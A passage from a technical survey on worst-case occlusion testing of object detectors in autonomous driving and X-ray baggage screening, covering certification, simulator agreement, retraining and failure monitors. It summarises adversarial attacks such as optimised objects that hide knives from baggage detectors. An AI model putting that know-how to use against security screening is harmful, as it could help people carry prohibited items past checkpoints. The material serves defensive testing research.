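Since a patch may contain anything, the guarantee also covers an ordinary bin that fits inside the patch. But other real objects can be too large to fit. In an image of 1,000 × 500 pixels, a 1% patch is a square with sides of about 71 pixels, and a parked car in front of a pedestrian can easily fill ten times that area.

The occluder's size matters because ObjectSeeker removes misleading pixels and relies on the evidence that remains. A large occluder does harm mostly by hiding evidence, which masking can't restore. If a car hides a pedestrian up to the chest, every mask that removes the car leaves at most the head and shoulders. If the detector can't recognise a person from those, ObjectSeeker can't certify that the pedestrian will be detected. Xiang and colleagues found that larger patches steadily lowered the certified share when they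 lay over the object, but barely changed it when they lay beside it. They exclude patches that hide the whole object.

But a refused certificate doesn't show that the detector would miss the target. A lamp post in front of the middle of a person's body leaves both sides visible, while a vertical mask that removes the post also removes one side. For ordinary occluders, the patch guarantee is therefore too strict about appearance as well as too limited in size.

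An occlusion guarantee would need to cover solid objects from a stated list, at every placement that leaves the target's visible fraction above *v*<sub>min</sub>. OccRob's formula is closer to this, and could also represent simple X-ray overlap. Setting the occluder's colour *ζ* to *t* times the original pixel reproduces the image of a uniform layer that transmits a fraction *t* of the beam. Guo and colleagues did not test this X-ray case.

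### The limits in 2025 and 2026

No certificate in this literature yet covers both a full-size detector and a large, realistic occluder. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) conclude that formal verification is not yet applicable to large detection models. The most advanced example they cite is a 2025 runway detector by Nirala and Sarkar, based on the older YOLOv2 and certified on 128 × 128 crops against small changes to every pixel. They also describe median smoothing, which gives guarantees for a detector by running it on about 2,000 noisy copies of each image. These guarantees cover only changes of limited total size.

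The verification competition has not adopted larger detectors either. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still lists as its detector benchmark a YOLOv2 with a much smaller network at its core.

Most progress on patches has been for classifiers. Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, treat the patch's position as a variable, as OccRob had done, but replace the exact problem with an easier one. They divide the image into groups of pixels and let the attacker change *k* groups, each by at most *ε*. The easier problem limits only the total change over all groups to *kε*. This also allows attacks that the exact problem rules out, such as changing two groups by *ε*/2 each when *k* is 1. A proof therefore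 still holds for real patches, but it can fail even when no real patch would succeed.

For 5 × 5-pixel images and a network with 40 hidden neurons, the exact version took 116 seconds and the easier one took 0.08. On full 28 × 28 digits, the easier version verified 91% of images for another network with 40 hidden neurons, compared with 70% for the best existing method. But the existing methods had to allow changes across the whole image, so part of the gap comes from their harder task. The patch also covered only four pixels, with a combined change of 0.1 in Euclidean norm, or 0.05 per pixel if spread evenly, whereas an opaque object can change a pixel by 1.

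*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a program for larger classifiers that guarantees a warning instead of a correct answer. The program masks the image in many places and warns if any masked version gets a different label or a low confidence. On ImageNet photographs with a 2% patch, this narrowed the gap between ordinary and certified accuracy from 9.1 percentage points to 0.1. The paper calls this "certified detection", meaning detection of the attack rather than of an object. A car could slow down when warned. But with large ordinary occluders, masking would often change the result, and the warnings would probably be too frequent to be useful.

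A completed proof still depends on how the computer rounds numbers. Many verifiers model the network in exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds at every step. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could in principle both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample can overturn a proof only if it meets the limits with no tolerance when the organisers run the network. A tester who relies on a proof should therefore ask for some margin, such as a proven confidence clearly above the detector's threshold.

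## What a discovered failure shows

A proof covers every allowed placement, but a search returns only examples. Each example is an arrangement in which one detector missed its target in one simulation or recording. That is enough to refute a claim that the detector never fails there. Whether it is evidence about anything wider depends on further checks:

| Check | Likely explanation if the failure doesn't pass |
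|---|---|
| Did the detector find the target before the change? | The added or moved object didn't cause the miss |
| Does the miss recur when the same test runs again? | Random noise or timing |
| Does it recur after small shifts? | The region of failure is very small |
| Does it occur on another detector? | The weakness belongs to one model |
| Does it occur in another simulator and with real sensors? | The simulator's images or movements caused it |
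| Could the arrangement occur in use? | The test allowed unrealistic scenes |

A failure can be worth reporting even if it doesn't pass every check. X-Adv's objects, for example, kept most of their effect on other detectors and in real scans but lost much of it after small shifts. A miss that occurs on only one detector still matters to anyone who relies on that detector. Simulator labels also need checking, because a fully hidden pedestrian labeled as a target is wrongly counted as a miss.

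### Which targets the detector could find

The check on the unchanged scene can remove most of a test set. In *AdvMTO*, only 181 of the 450 plain traffic cones reached the required confidence of 0.3 on all three detectors. These came from 86 of the 150 scenes, so 64 scenes dropped out completely.

The main results therefore cover only cones that all three detectors could find. This makes the detectors easier to compare, but it leaves out cones that only some of them found. Someone buying one detector would want results for every cone that detector found.

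Changing the eligibility rule also changes the success rate slightly. The same altered cone fooled BEVFormer, a camera-based detector, in 149 of 175 placements under one rule and 153 of 179 under another. For BEVFusion, which combines cameras with LiDAR, the success rate was 22.9% under one rule and 21.1% under another. Each percentage should therefore be reported with its own count of eligible targets.

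A larger problem arises when the tester changes the simulation after choosing the targets. BEVFusion uses the current LiDAR sweep and nine earlier ones. The researchers chose 181 placements using cones present in all ten sweeps, then tested the altered cone in the current sweep only, where it counted as missed in 77.9% of placements. Even for the plain cone, this change lowered BEVFusion's average confidence from 0.44 to 0.33, barely above the threshold. BEVFusion would probably have missed many of the plain cones too, so the 77.9% may include many failures that the alteration didn't cause.

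When the researchers evaluated BEVFusion again with no deliberate changes, one of the 181 plain cones fell below 0.3, so a target close to the threshold can become a "failure" by chance.

### Many frames from one scene

Like consecutive video frames, different placements in one scene are not independent trials, because they share the same background and lighting. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent observations such data are worth:

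$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

*n* is the number of observations, *m* is the number per scene, and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same scene. For 1,000 frames from ten scenes, with a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives about 20. It gives 1,000 with no correlation and ten with perfect correlation.

*AdvMTO* allows for this by resampling whole scenes. A program draws 86 scenes at random from the original 86, with repeats allowed, and keeps all the placements from each scene together. It then recalculates the result and repeats this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

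By this method, the altered cone's success rate was 4.4 percentage points higher when the cone was in every LiDAR sweep than when it was only in the current one. The interval ran from −4.6 to 13.3 points, so the data don't establish a difference. The intervals cover variation between scenes but not between repeated attempts to optimise the cone, because the researchers optimised each version only once in their main comparisons.

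Guided searches increase the clustering of misses within scenes, because they return to scenes where they have already found misses. Fifty misses in one scene may all come from the same unusual background, so they are weaker evidence of a general problem than one miss in each of 50 scenes. A tester should therefore report the number of scenes with at least one miss as well as the total number of misses.

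### Small shifts and a second simulator

The size of the failure region can differ greatly between detectors. *AdvMTO* optimised a separate cone for each detector, then moved the finished cones to other distances and angles. BEVFormer's average confidence for its cone was 0.07 at the distance used for optimisation. At a distance about 50% greater, it was 0.60, well above the threshold. For DeepInteraction, which combines cameras and LiDAR, the average stayed at about 0.05 or below at every distance and angle tested. These cones had specially altered surfaces, so the figures don't apply to ordinary objects, but the same check works for any placement.

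A failure may also depend on the simulator. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020, *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*) tested PeVi, a system that warns drivers about pedestrians, by running the same search in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. A car drove along a straight road while one unoccluded pedestrian crossed. The search varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting point, direction and speed to find encounters in which the two came close in distance and time.

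Each simulator produced 400 dangerous encounters. PeVi failed to detect the pedestrian in 229 of those from PreScan and 236 of those from Pro-SiVIC. The researchers then ran each of these failures in the other simulator:

| Found in | Repeated in | Failures | Still dangerous and undetected | Still dangerous but detected | No longer dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | Pro-SiVIC | 229 | 78 | 45 | 106 |
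| Pro-SiVIC | PreScan | 236 | 212 | 0 | 24 |

Only 34% of the failures found in PreScan recurred in Pro-SiVIC, while 90% of those found in Pro-SiVIC recurred in PreScan. Much of the disagreement had little to do with detection, because in 106 of the PreScan cases the car and the pedestrian no longer came close enough in Pro-SiVIC for the encounter to count as dangerous. In the 123 cases that remained dangerous, PeVi still missed the pedestrian 63% of the time.

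The two sets of failures also appeared to have different causes, so an engineer using only one simulator could easily have tried to fix the wrong problem. In PreScan, most failures involved a car travelling faster than 68 km/h, whereas in Pro-SiVIC most depended on the pedestrian's direction and speed. The only shared pattern was that PeVi failed in every generated encounter at 72 km/h or more.

Borg and colleagues recommend using several simulators and choosing objectives that depend as little as possible on a simulator's internal models. The estimated time to collision, which depended on the simulated sensor, differed most between the two simulators they compared. A detector test can only partly follow the second recommendation, because its objective has to include the detector's response to simulated images.

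A search can also run both simulators from the start. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) tested three lane-keeping programs this way, favouring roads on which the simulators agreed. On average, 70% of the failures held across simulators, compared with 47% when the search used only one. The approach of *Two is Better Than One* (2023), which searches separately in two simulators and then combines the results, achieved 65%, so most of the gain came from having a second simulator at all. Two simulators can still agree on a failure that is not a real fault, because they can share the same unrealistic feature.

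### From simulation to a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, used a real car and a pedestrian dummy to check failures found in simulation. In the scenario, the car turned right while the pedestrian crossed, hesitated in the road and walked on. In about 2% of the 1,294 simulated versions, the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other, which the researchers counted as unsafe.

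Seven of the simulated versions were repeated on the track. The two that were unsafe in simulation were unsafe in five of eight track runs, including one collision. The five that were safe in simulation were unsafe in one of 15. The sample was small, but the simulation was useful for choosing dangerous tests.

Repeated runs of the same version varied a lot. In one of the two unsafe versions, the smallest distance ranged from 2.1 to 6.2 metres over four runs. Part of the variation probably came from the dummy, which someone started by hand at the end of a countdown. But the car's software also behaved differently in five identical simulations. A single run is therefore weak evidence, whether it ends in a failure or not.

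*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports a closed-road test in which a pedestrian suddenly emerged from behind an obstruction, in a layout similar to one its program had generated. The car failed to react in time in 11 of 15 runs. This is good evidence that the failure is repeatable outside a simulator. However, fifteen runs of one layout are not enough to estimate how common such failures are, and the late reactions could have come from the detector, the tracker or the planner.

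### Confident about the wrong object

A high confidence score does not rule out a miss, because the detector may be confident about another object. In *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation*, this happened to Grounding DINO when a wall of food items hid the target. Each column covers 75 scenes, and "visible" means that the camera saw at least 40 pixels of the target:

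| Items in front of the target | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes with the target visible | 100% | 100% | 67% | 12% |
| Average confidence | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Scenes in which the detector reported the target | 95% | 97% | 95% | 92% |

Grounding DINO's confidence hardly changed as the target became less visible. Under heavy occlusion (fewer than 40 visible pixels), none of its confident boxes overlapped the target enough to count as correct; they lay on similar objects nearby. Even with the target in full view, only 29% of its confident boxes were correct, because many enclosed the whole group of objects. So part of the problem is that Grounding DINO was poor at picking out one item in a group even without occlusion.

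In two other models that take prompts, OWLv2 and SAM 3, the correlation between confidence and visible pixels was 0.45 and 0.25 respectively, compared with zero for Grounding DINO. Yet the share of their confident detections that lay on the target fell from 100% with three items in front of it to 0% with 12.

The ring layout produced the opposite error. The target stayed visible in all but one scene, but the share of scenes in which Grounding DINO reported it fell from 100% to about 40% as the ring became denser. A tester who looked only at confidence would have concluded that the ring hid the target and the wall didn't.

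The result held in a second simulator, where the correlation for Grounding DINO was 0.08 over 300 cluttered scenes. In real video, its confidence did fall with visibility, from 0.73 for fully visible objects to 0.53 for those the study counted as occluded. It still output a box in 99% of the 138 occluded frames, and 94% of those boxes didn't match the tracked object.

The 94% may overstate the confusion between objects. A match required an IoU above 0.5 with the annotation, which covers only the visible part of the object. A box around the full extent of a mostly hidden object could therefore fail to match even if the detector had found the right object. Six of the nine clips contained only one object of the relevant kind, so there was no similar object to mistake for it, but 92% of their occluded frames still had no match.

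A search that tries to lower a detector's confidence can overlook a failure if its objective counts boxes that belong to other people. Suppose the objective is the highest confidence of any "pedestrian" box in the image. If a second pedestrian stands beside the target, that confidence can stay at 0.9 after a van has hidden the target, and the search will discard a placement that makes the detector miss the target. The objective should therefore use only boxes that match the target, and each box should count for only one person.

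Matching detections to the target prevents the test from scoring the wrong object, but the score may then drop suddenly from high to zero, which gives a greedy or Bayesian search little information about which occlusion to try next. Recording the visible fraction of the target for every failure would separate misses caused by hiding the target from those caused by clutter around it.

### From a miss to an accident

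A detector failure can happen without a system failure, and vice versa. A detector failure is a wrong output, such as a missing box. A system failure breaks a requirement for the whole vehicle or checkpoint, such as avoiding a collision or stopping a bag that contains a knife.

Fremont and colleagues replayed the car's recorded data to find out what caused their six unsafe track runs. One run ended in a collision, which they attributed to perception because the software had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least one second. They attributed another run to a wrong prediction of where the pedestrian would walk, and the other four to the planner, which kept switching between yielding and overtaking. A better detector would probably not have prevented most of these failures.

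Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, related detection to braking distance without simulating the braking. They ran five detectors on simulated approaches to a stop sign at 48 km/h and averaged the confidences, counting any value below 0.2 as zero. The average had to reach 0.75 before the car was about 26 metres from the sign, its stopping distance. The car covers slightly more than half of that distance during a one-second reaction time and the rest while braking.

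In one case, a tree partly covered the sign in heavy rain, fog and low sun. The detectors' average confidence at the stopping distance was about 0.70, narrowly below the required 0.75. Vassilev and colleagues chose that threshold for this scenario and don't present it as a general safety limit. Some detectors may still have recognised the sign. Four at 0.875 and one at zero would give the same average, and a car with one of those four could have braked in time. The confidence was also unstable, which is more worrying. It rose above 0.75 as the car came closer, then fell well below it, and settled only about 8 metres from the sign.

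A parked ambulance that partly hid the sign in clear weather had a much worse effect. The average confidence was nearly zero at the stopping distance and did not reach 0.75 until the car was 13.55 metres from the sign. Braking alone takes about 12.4 metres, so a car that waited for that confidence before braking would have had less than a tenth of a second to react. It would almost certainly have passed the sign before stopping, unless a map or another sensor had already indicated the sign.

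These are two of eight simulated cases that Vassilev and colleagues picked from about 2,000 to illustrate poor performance, so they don't indicate how often it occurs. The researchers also made two drives with a real camera and a person partly in front of the sign. At 40 km/h, the average confidence was about zero at the stopping distance. At 16 km/h, it dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 as the car approached but recovered before the stopping distance. Vassilev and colleagues class both drives as unsafe, although the slower car could still have stopped in time. Without a drive past the uncovered sign, it is hard to tell how much the person lowered the confidence.

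Very small detection errors can also cause a crash. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, fed incorrect boxes directly to two planners in simulated traffic. They looked for errors that caused a collision but lowered the nuScenes detection score as little as possible. This score combines mAP with measures of box accuracy.

The search first removed one vehicle from the planner's input for the whole drive. If the planner's car crashed, the next step was to find the shortest gap in detection that still caused the crash. The search then replaced randomly chosen missing boxes with slightly misplaced ones, keeping a change if the score rose and the car still crashed.

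In a left turn across traffic, one missing box among 390 was enough to cause a collision when combined with position errors averaging 6 centimetres and small errors in direction. This sequence scored 0.98 out of 1, and most of the sequences the search found scored higher than 99% of the real detector's results on recorded scenes. Before the search, the researchers had tuned the system until it had no collisions in 100 random samples of typical errors per scenario. By the rule of three, that rules out only collision rates above about 3%, so it is compatible with the failures found later.

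The search created these errors directly, so the experiment doesn't show that a real occluder could produce them. It still shows why a tester can't infer safe driving from a good detection score. If possible, an occlusion test should also run the rest of the system to see what happens after a miss.

### Are extreme arrangements too rare to matter?

Even a repeatable failure with serious consequences may never occur in use. A worst-case search selects arrangements because they are extreme, so critics can reasonably object that nobody will ever encounter them. Some evidence supports this objection. When Sadeghi and colleagues made small random changes to their error sequences, the share that still caused a collision fell quickly, while the detection scores stayed high for longer.

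Under their error model, most of the sequences were quite typical of the detector, but that doesn't make a collision likely. The risk is the combined probability of all the sequences that cause a collision, and the researchers had no practical way to calculate it. They conclude that they can't show whether this probability exceeds a given safety limit.

One reply to the objection is that a large fleet encounters rare situations regularly. If each encounter has a probability *p* of failure, the probability of at least one failure in *N* independent encounters is

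$$1-(1-p)^N\approx 1-e^{-Np}$$

A fleet of 100,000 cars that each passed 50 partly hidden pedestrians a day would have about 1.8 billion such encounters a year. If *p*, the probability of failure per encounter, were one in a billion, the fleet would average about two failures a year, with an 84% chance of at least one in a given year. If *p* were one in a trillion, it would average one failure in about 550 years. A large fleet therefore makes some, but not all, rare failures important.

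The tester can estimate part of *p* by examining the area around a discovered failure. Suppose traffic data suggest that one encounter in ten million resembles the failed arrangement, and the detector misses the pedestrian in 300 of 1,000 random examples of these encounters. This area alone contributes three failures per 100 million encounters, or about 55 a year for the imagined fleet. The total could be higher, since the search may have missed other areas. The hardest part is getting reliable traffic data for such unusual arrangements.

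The other reply is that an adversary can choose the arrangement deliberately. The risk then depends on whether that person could find the arrangement and reproduce it accurately enough, not on how often it occurs in ordinary luggage or traffic. A failure that disappears after a small shift, or that occurs only on a detector nobody uses, is a much smaller threat. This reply is stronger for baggage screening, where some people try to hide prohibited items, while the argument about fleets is usually more relevant to pedestrian detection.

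## Training detectors on the failures found

A developer who has found harmful placements can add images of them to the training set, with the correct boxes, and retrain the detector. This often helps, but the retrained detector may now fail at placements that the first search didn't return, so the developer has to search again and, if necessary, retrain again.

### The loop as a min-max problem

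Written as a single problem, the loop is

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[\max_{p\in A(S)}L\big(f_w(R(S,o_p)),y\big)+L\big(f_w(R(S)),y\big)\Big]$$

where *w* stands for the detector's weights and 𝔼 is the average over training scenes. The inner maximum is the worst-case test. The outer minimum is training, which adjusts the weights until even the worst placement has a low loss. The last term is the loss on the unaltered scene, and it keeps the detector from getting worse on ordinary images.

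In practice, a program alternates between the two steps. It finds a bad placement for the current weights, adjusts the weights to lower the loss there, and searches again with the new weights. Suppose three placements have losses of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, and training on the worst one changes them to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.2. Retesting only the first placement would give a loss of 0.2, but the worst-case loss across all three has only fallen from 0.9 to 0.7.

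A thorough search at every training step is usually too slow. X-Adv, the attack on baggage detectors, took about 68 seconds to find locations and shapes for ten images. At that speed, searching once through the roughly 7,100 training images of OPIXray would take 13 hours. Liu and colleagues allowed up to 100 passes for ordinary training, and 100 passes with the search included would take eight weeks on one graphics card. Developers therefore tend to train with a much weaker search than a good test would use.

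### A network that learns what to hide

Wang, Shrivastava and Gupta (2017), in *A-Fast-RCNN*, trained a second network to choose the occlusions. They argued that some occlusions are so rare that even a very large dataset won't contain them, so the training program has to create them.

Their program hides parts of the detector's internal features instead of parts of the image. The detector, Fast R-CNN, converts each candidate region into a small grid of features. In the smaller of their main networks, AlexNet, this grid has 6 × 6 cells with 256 numbers each. Hiding a cell means setting all its numbers to zero. Training has three stages:

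1. The detector trains alone for 10,000 steps.
2. The program slides a 2 × 2 window over each object's grid, hides the cells under it, and notes the position with the highest classification loss. The masking network learns to predict these positions for another 10,000 steps, while the detector stays fixed.
3. Both networks train together. The masking network scores every cell, and the program hides 12 cells drawn at random from the 18 with the highest scores. The detector learns to recognise the object from the other 24, and the masking network learns from the masks that hurt the detector most.

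Each training batch contains two images, and the program leaves one of them unaltered. Wang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the hidden cells on VOC 2007, a collection of everyday photographs:

| Training with AlexNet | mAP |
|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 57.0 |
| Random cells | 57.3 |
| Worst window, found by trying them all | 57.7 |
| Masking network, fixed after stage 2 | 57.5 |
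| Masking network, trained with the detector | 58.5 |

The fixed masking network did slightly worse than the exhaustive search, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the network getting no feedback from the detector as it changed. That supports repeating the search during training. But the paper gives only one result per method, so gaps of a few tenths of a point could be noise.

With a larger network, VGG16, mAP rose from 69.1 to 71.4 on VOC 2007 and from 66.4 to 69.0 on VOC 2012. These gains of 2.3 and 2.6 points, the paper's main results, also reflect the use of a third network that rotated groups of features to imitate changes in an object's shape. Occlusion alone raised mAP on VOC 2007 to 71.0, a gain of 1.9 points. The effect varied widely by class, with bottles and potted plants gaining 9 points each and sheep losing almost 5.

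All of these scores come from the ordinary test photographs, on which the detector improved on average. Wang and colleagues did not search the trained detector for harmful placements, so it is unknown whether its worst case improved. Zeroing features imitates only the loss of evidence, while a real occluder adds its own appearance, which can mislead a detector in other ways.

### Patches that move during training

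Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, ran a strong search after training, though on image classifiers rather than detectors. They used two datasets of 32 × 32-pixel images, CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of animals and vehicles) and GTSRB (German traffic signs).

Their search adds a square patch covering a sixteenth of the picture and keeps it out of the central 10 × 10 pixels. At each step, it changes the patch's pixels to raise the classifier's loss. It then tries shifting the patch two pixels up, down, left and right, and makes the most harmful of these moves if any of them raises the loss. Training used 25 steps per picture and left half of each batch clean. The final test was much stronger, with 33 attempts per picture of 100 or 1,000 steps each, and a single success counted as an error. These are error rates in per cent:

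| Patches used in training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, searched | Signs, clean | Signs, searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7 | 100.0 | 2.7 | 98.8 |
| Random pixels, random location | 9.1 | 99.9 | 2.0 | 79.9 |
| Optimised pixels, fixed location | 10.1 | 85.1 | 2.1 | 93.9 |
| Optimised pixels, random location | 9.1 | 63.3 | 2.1 | 16.4 |
| Optimised pixels and location | 8.8 | 45.1 | 2.7 | 10.6 |

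Optimising the location as well as the pixels gave the lowest error under search on both datasets, without raising the error on clean pictures. However, trying four moves takes four extra runs of the classifier at each step. When Rao and colleagues limited every method to 50 runs per training picture, random locations did better than the full location search on CIFAR-10, with an error of 35.7% compared with 56.5%. On traffic signs, a search that tried only one random direction per step did best, with an error of 10.4% compared with 20.0% for random locations.

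So the location search is not always the best use of a fixed training budget. But an ordinary suitcase or parked car has no pixels to optimise, so the only choice is between random and searched placements. These experiments don't show which is better in that case.

### Retraining the baggage detectors

Liu and colleagues tried two kinds of retraining against X-Adv. The simpler one needed no search. For each training image, they pasted one to four plain patches at random places and mixed the altered images with an equal number of clean ones. The other trained the detector on objects that X-Adv had optimised. These are mAP values on OPIXray:

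| Detector | Training | Clean | With X-Adv objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOAM | Ordinary | 74.06 | 23.05 |
| DOAM | Random plain patches | 73.94 | 46.69 |
| SSD | Ordinary | 72.23 | 19.20 |
| SSD | X-Adv objects | 73.49 | 53.47 |

Training on plain random patches recovered 46% of the mAP that DOAM had lost, and training on X-Adv objects recovered 65% of the mAP that SSD had lost. These percentages aren't a fair comparison of the methods because the detectors differ. Still, random patches require almost no extra computation, so a developer should try them before running a search in every training step.

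Liu and colleagues also trained SSD on images with small changes to every pixel, the most common form of adversarial training. With X-Adv objects in the image, this training lowered SSD's average precision from 24.11 to 20.19 for folding knives and from 13.37 to 5.32 for multi-tool knives. In their conference slides, they conclude that such training cannot defend against X-Adv because changes to pixels differ too much from added objects.

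However, training on one kind of failure can give some protection against another. *PBCAT* (2025) describes detectors trained on small optimised patches combined with faint changes across the whole image. A Faster R-CNN trained this way detected people with an average precision of 60.2% and 56.4% under two attacks that use patterned textures, which differ from both the patches and the faint changes used in training. On one texture attack, *PBCAT* reports an improvement of 29.7% over earlier defences.

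In real scans, DOAM's mAP with X-Adv objects rose from 33.16 to 51.16 after training with plain patches. A detector trained on X-Adv objects reached 59.15, but its average precision was 89.18 for scissors and only 17.54 for utility knives. A checkpoint operator who looked only at the mAP would not see that the detector was still very poor at detecting utility knives.

### Repairing positional blind spots

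An and colleagues used their maps of blind spots in robot policies to decide where to collect new training data. People steered the robot arm through the task while an irrelevant object stood in one of the blind spots, and the researchers kept the successful runs as examples. They then fine-tuned each policy with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

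The overall failure rate fell by 40% to 85% in relative terms across five policies and two benchmarks. UniVLA had the smallest reduction, from 15% of trials to 9%, and π<sub>0</sub> had the largest, from 27% to 4%. An and colleagues measured these rates over the whole surface, so the repair didn't just move the failures out of the mapped cells.

It's less clear how much the maps contributed. The paper doesn't compare them with the same number of examples collected at random positions, and any extra practice with an irrelevant object on the table might have helped. Map quality also didn't predict the size of the gain. The search had its highest F1 on π<sub>0.5</sub>, but that policy's failure rate fell by only about half, from 31% to 16%.

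An and colleagues repeated the repair for π<sub>0.5</sub>. The failure rate fell to 8% after the second round but rose to 10% after the third. A developer should therefore test after every round and keep the version with the lowest failure rate.

### Why the old failures are a poor final test

Rao and colleagues trained a traffic-sign classifier with patches at one fixed location. Its error was 3.0% with the patch at that location, about the same as on clean pictures, but 93.9% when the search could move the patch. The classifier was still nearly as vulnerable as one with no special training, but a developer who retested only the old location would have concluded that the problem was solved.

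A new search can also be too weak to find the remaining failures. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained with 25-step patches at random locations had an error of 17% under a 25-step test and 57% under a 1,000-step test. With 100 steps, increasing the number of starting points from three to 30 raised its error from 18% to 33%. The test after retraining should therefore use a larger search budget than the training did, and preferably another search method, since a detector may have learned to resist only the arrangements that one method tends to find.

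The search must also run on the retrained detector. Liu and colleagues tested with different objects from those used in training, but they don't say whether they optimised the test objects against the retrained detectors. If they optimised them against the original detectors, the scores of 46.69 and 53.47 are probably too high, because X-Adv objects usually do less harm to detectors they weren't designed against.

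The training and test scenes also need to be separate. If the same 200 street scenes supply both the training failures and the final test, the detector may do well on the test only because it has learned those streets. It is better to set some scenes aside from the start and run the full search for worst-case occlusions on them only after training. The old failures are still useful for quickly checking that a later update hasn't undone the repair.

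### What ordinary images can lose

In many other settings, adversarial training makes a model less accurate on clean images, but this mostly didn't happen in the experiments with patches and added objects. DOAM lost 0.12 points of mAP on clean scans, SSD gained 1.26, and Rao and colleagues' best classifier made slightly fewer errors on clean CIFAR-10 images than the normally trained one.

Training on occluded objects can still make a detector worse in some ways. Wang and colleagues found new false alarms after training, such as a wheelchair labelled as a bicycle. They suggest that hiding the wheels of bicycles in training made the detector too likely to accept similar objects as bicycles. In street scenes, Braun and colleagues' detector became slightly worse at detecting mostly visible pedestrians when they added heavily occluded ones to its training set.

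The minimum visible fraction, *v*<sub>min</sub>, matters in training as well as in testing. If the search may hide a pedestrian completely while the label still says "pedestrian", the detector learns to report people who aren't visible, which leads to false alarms behind objects such as parked vans. Rao and colleagues kept patches out of the centre of the picture for a related reason, and accuracy dropped significantly without that rule.

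Unrealistic training images can also harm detection in the cases the developer wants to improve. *BGM* reports that on PIDray, ordinary Mixup raised a detector's mAP on easy images from 74.0 to 75.4 but lowered it on deliberately hidden items from 52.1 to 45.1. A method that blended in small patches of luggage background and colour raised mAP on hidden items to 52.9 and overall mAP from 68.4 to 70.1, without any search for failures.

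Even if the clean mAP is stable, the developer should compare false alarms and misses at the deployed threshold before and after retraining.

### A warning instead of a repair

Another option is to leave the detector unchanged and add a monitor that predicts when the detector has missed something. The system can then slow the car or send the bag to a human inspector. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) trained such a monitor to recognise images in which YOLOv8l had missed at least one person.

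The monitor compares two descriptions of the same image. One comes from YOLOv8l's internal features, and the other from DINO, a general-purpose vision network that learned from images without labels. The monitor first combines the detector's features with information from DINO. Two small encoders then turn the combined features and DINO's own output into lists of 64 numbers, *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub>, and the monitor calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

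$$s=\frac{e_1\cdot e_2}{\lVert e_1\rVert\,\lVert e_2\rVert}$$

Training pushes *s* towards 1 for images in which the detector found everyone and lowers it for the others. In use, the monitor rejects an image if *s* is below 0.843. Two random lists of 64 numbers typically have a cosine within about 0.125 of 0, so random output from the encoders would almost always trigger a warning. That is a sensible default for a safety device, although an unfamiliar image doesn't necessarily produce random output.

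Zimmermann and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor would wrongly reject 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone. On the COCO validation photographs, YOLOv8l found 64.3% of all people, and 84.5% of those in the images the monitor accepted. The rate was higher because the monitor removed images with many misses; the detector itself was unchanged, and it still missed about one person in six in the accepted images. The paper's main results don't include the total share of images rejected, which determines how often a car would have to slow down.

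The angle contributes less than the paper's emphasis suggests. Replacing it with a small ordinary network only lowered the result from 84.5% to 83.7%. A monitor that used DINO's features alone reached 69.1%, so most of the benefit seems to come from combining the two networks.

The monitor did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of images. Across six sets that included sketches, paintings and bad weather, recall averaged 29.1% without the monitor and 34.2% among the images it accepted. On the bad-weather set, the closest to driving, recall rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. The paper's results contradict its conclusion, which gives 85% for both familiar and unfamiliar images.

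The effect of a 5% false-alarm rate also depends on the setting. At a checkpoint, it would send one in 20 correctly processed bags for another look. In a car that processes ten frames a second, it would cause an average of one false warning every two seconds, although the warnings would probably come in bursts. The car would need a rule that combines several frames, which would delay its response. Running DINO alongside the detector adds further delay, which Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure.

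For baggage, Liu and colleagues tried a simpler monitor, a classifier that looks for specially shaped objects. They trained it on objects from another attack and tested it on X-Adv. On OPIXray, it classified only 63% of images correctly, and they concluded that it failed to generalise. Yet its area under the curve was 98%, which means it had a 98% chance of scoring a random altered image higher than a random clean one. The main fault was therefore probably the threshold, which a few labelled examples might correct. The classifier would still give no warning when ordinary luggage hides a knife.

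Zimmermann and colleagues did not test their monitor against deliberate attacks or search for harmful occlusions. A worst-case test of the combined system should count a failure only when the detector misses the target and the monitor accepts the image. The search would then look for occlusion placements that cause both errors. The monitor's average results can't show how many such placements exist.

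## Occlusion tests in regulation and safety cases

Official occlusion tests use a few fixed layouts instead of searching for the worst case, because a regulator has to decide whether a finished car meets the law and needs a test that gives the same result in any laboratory. Developers can repeatedly search and retrain for as long as their budget lasts.

### The hidden child in FMVSS 127

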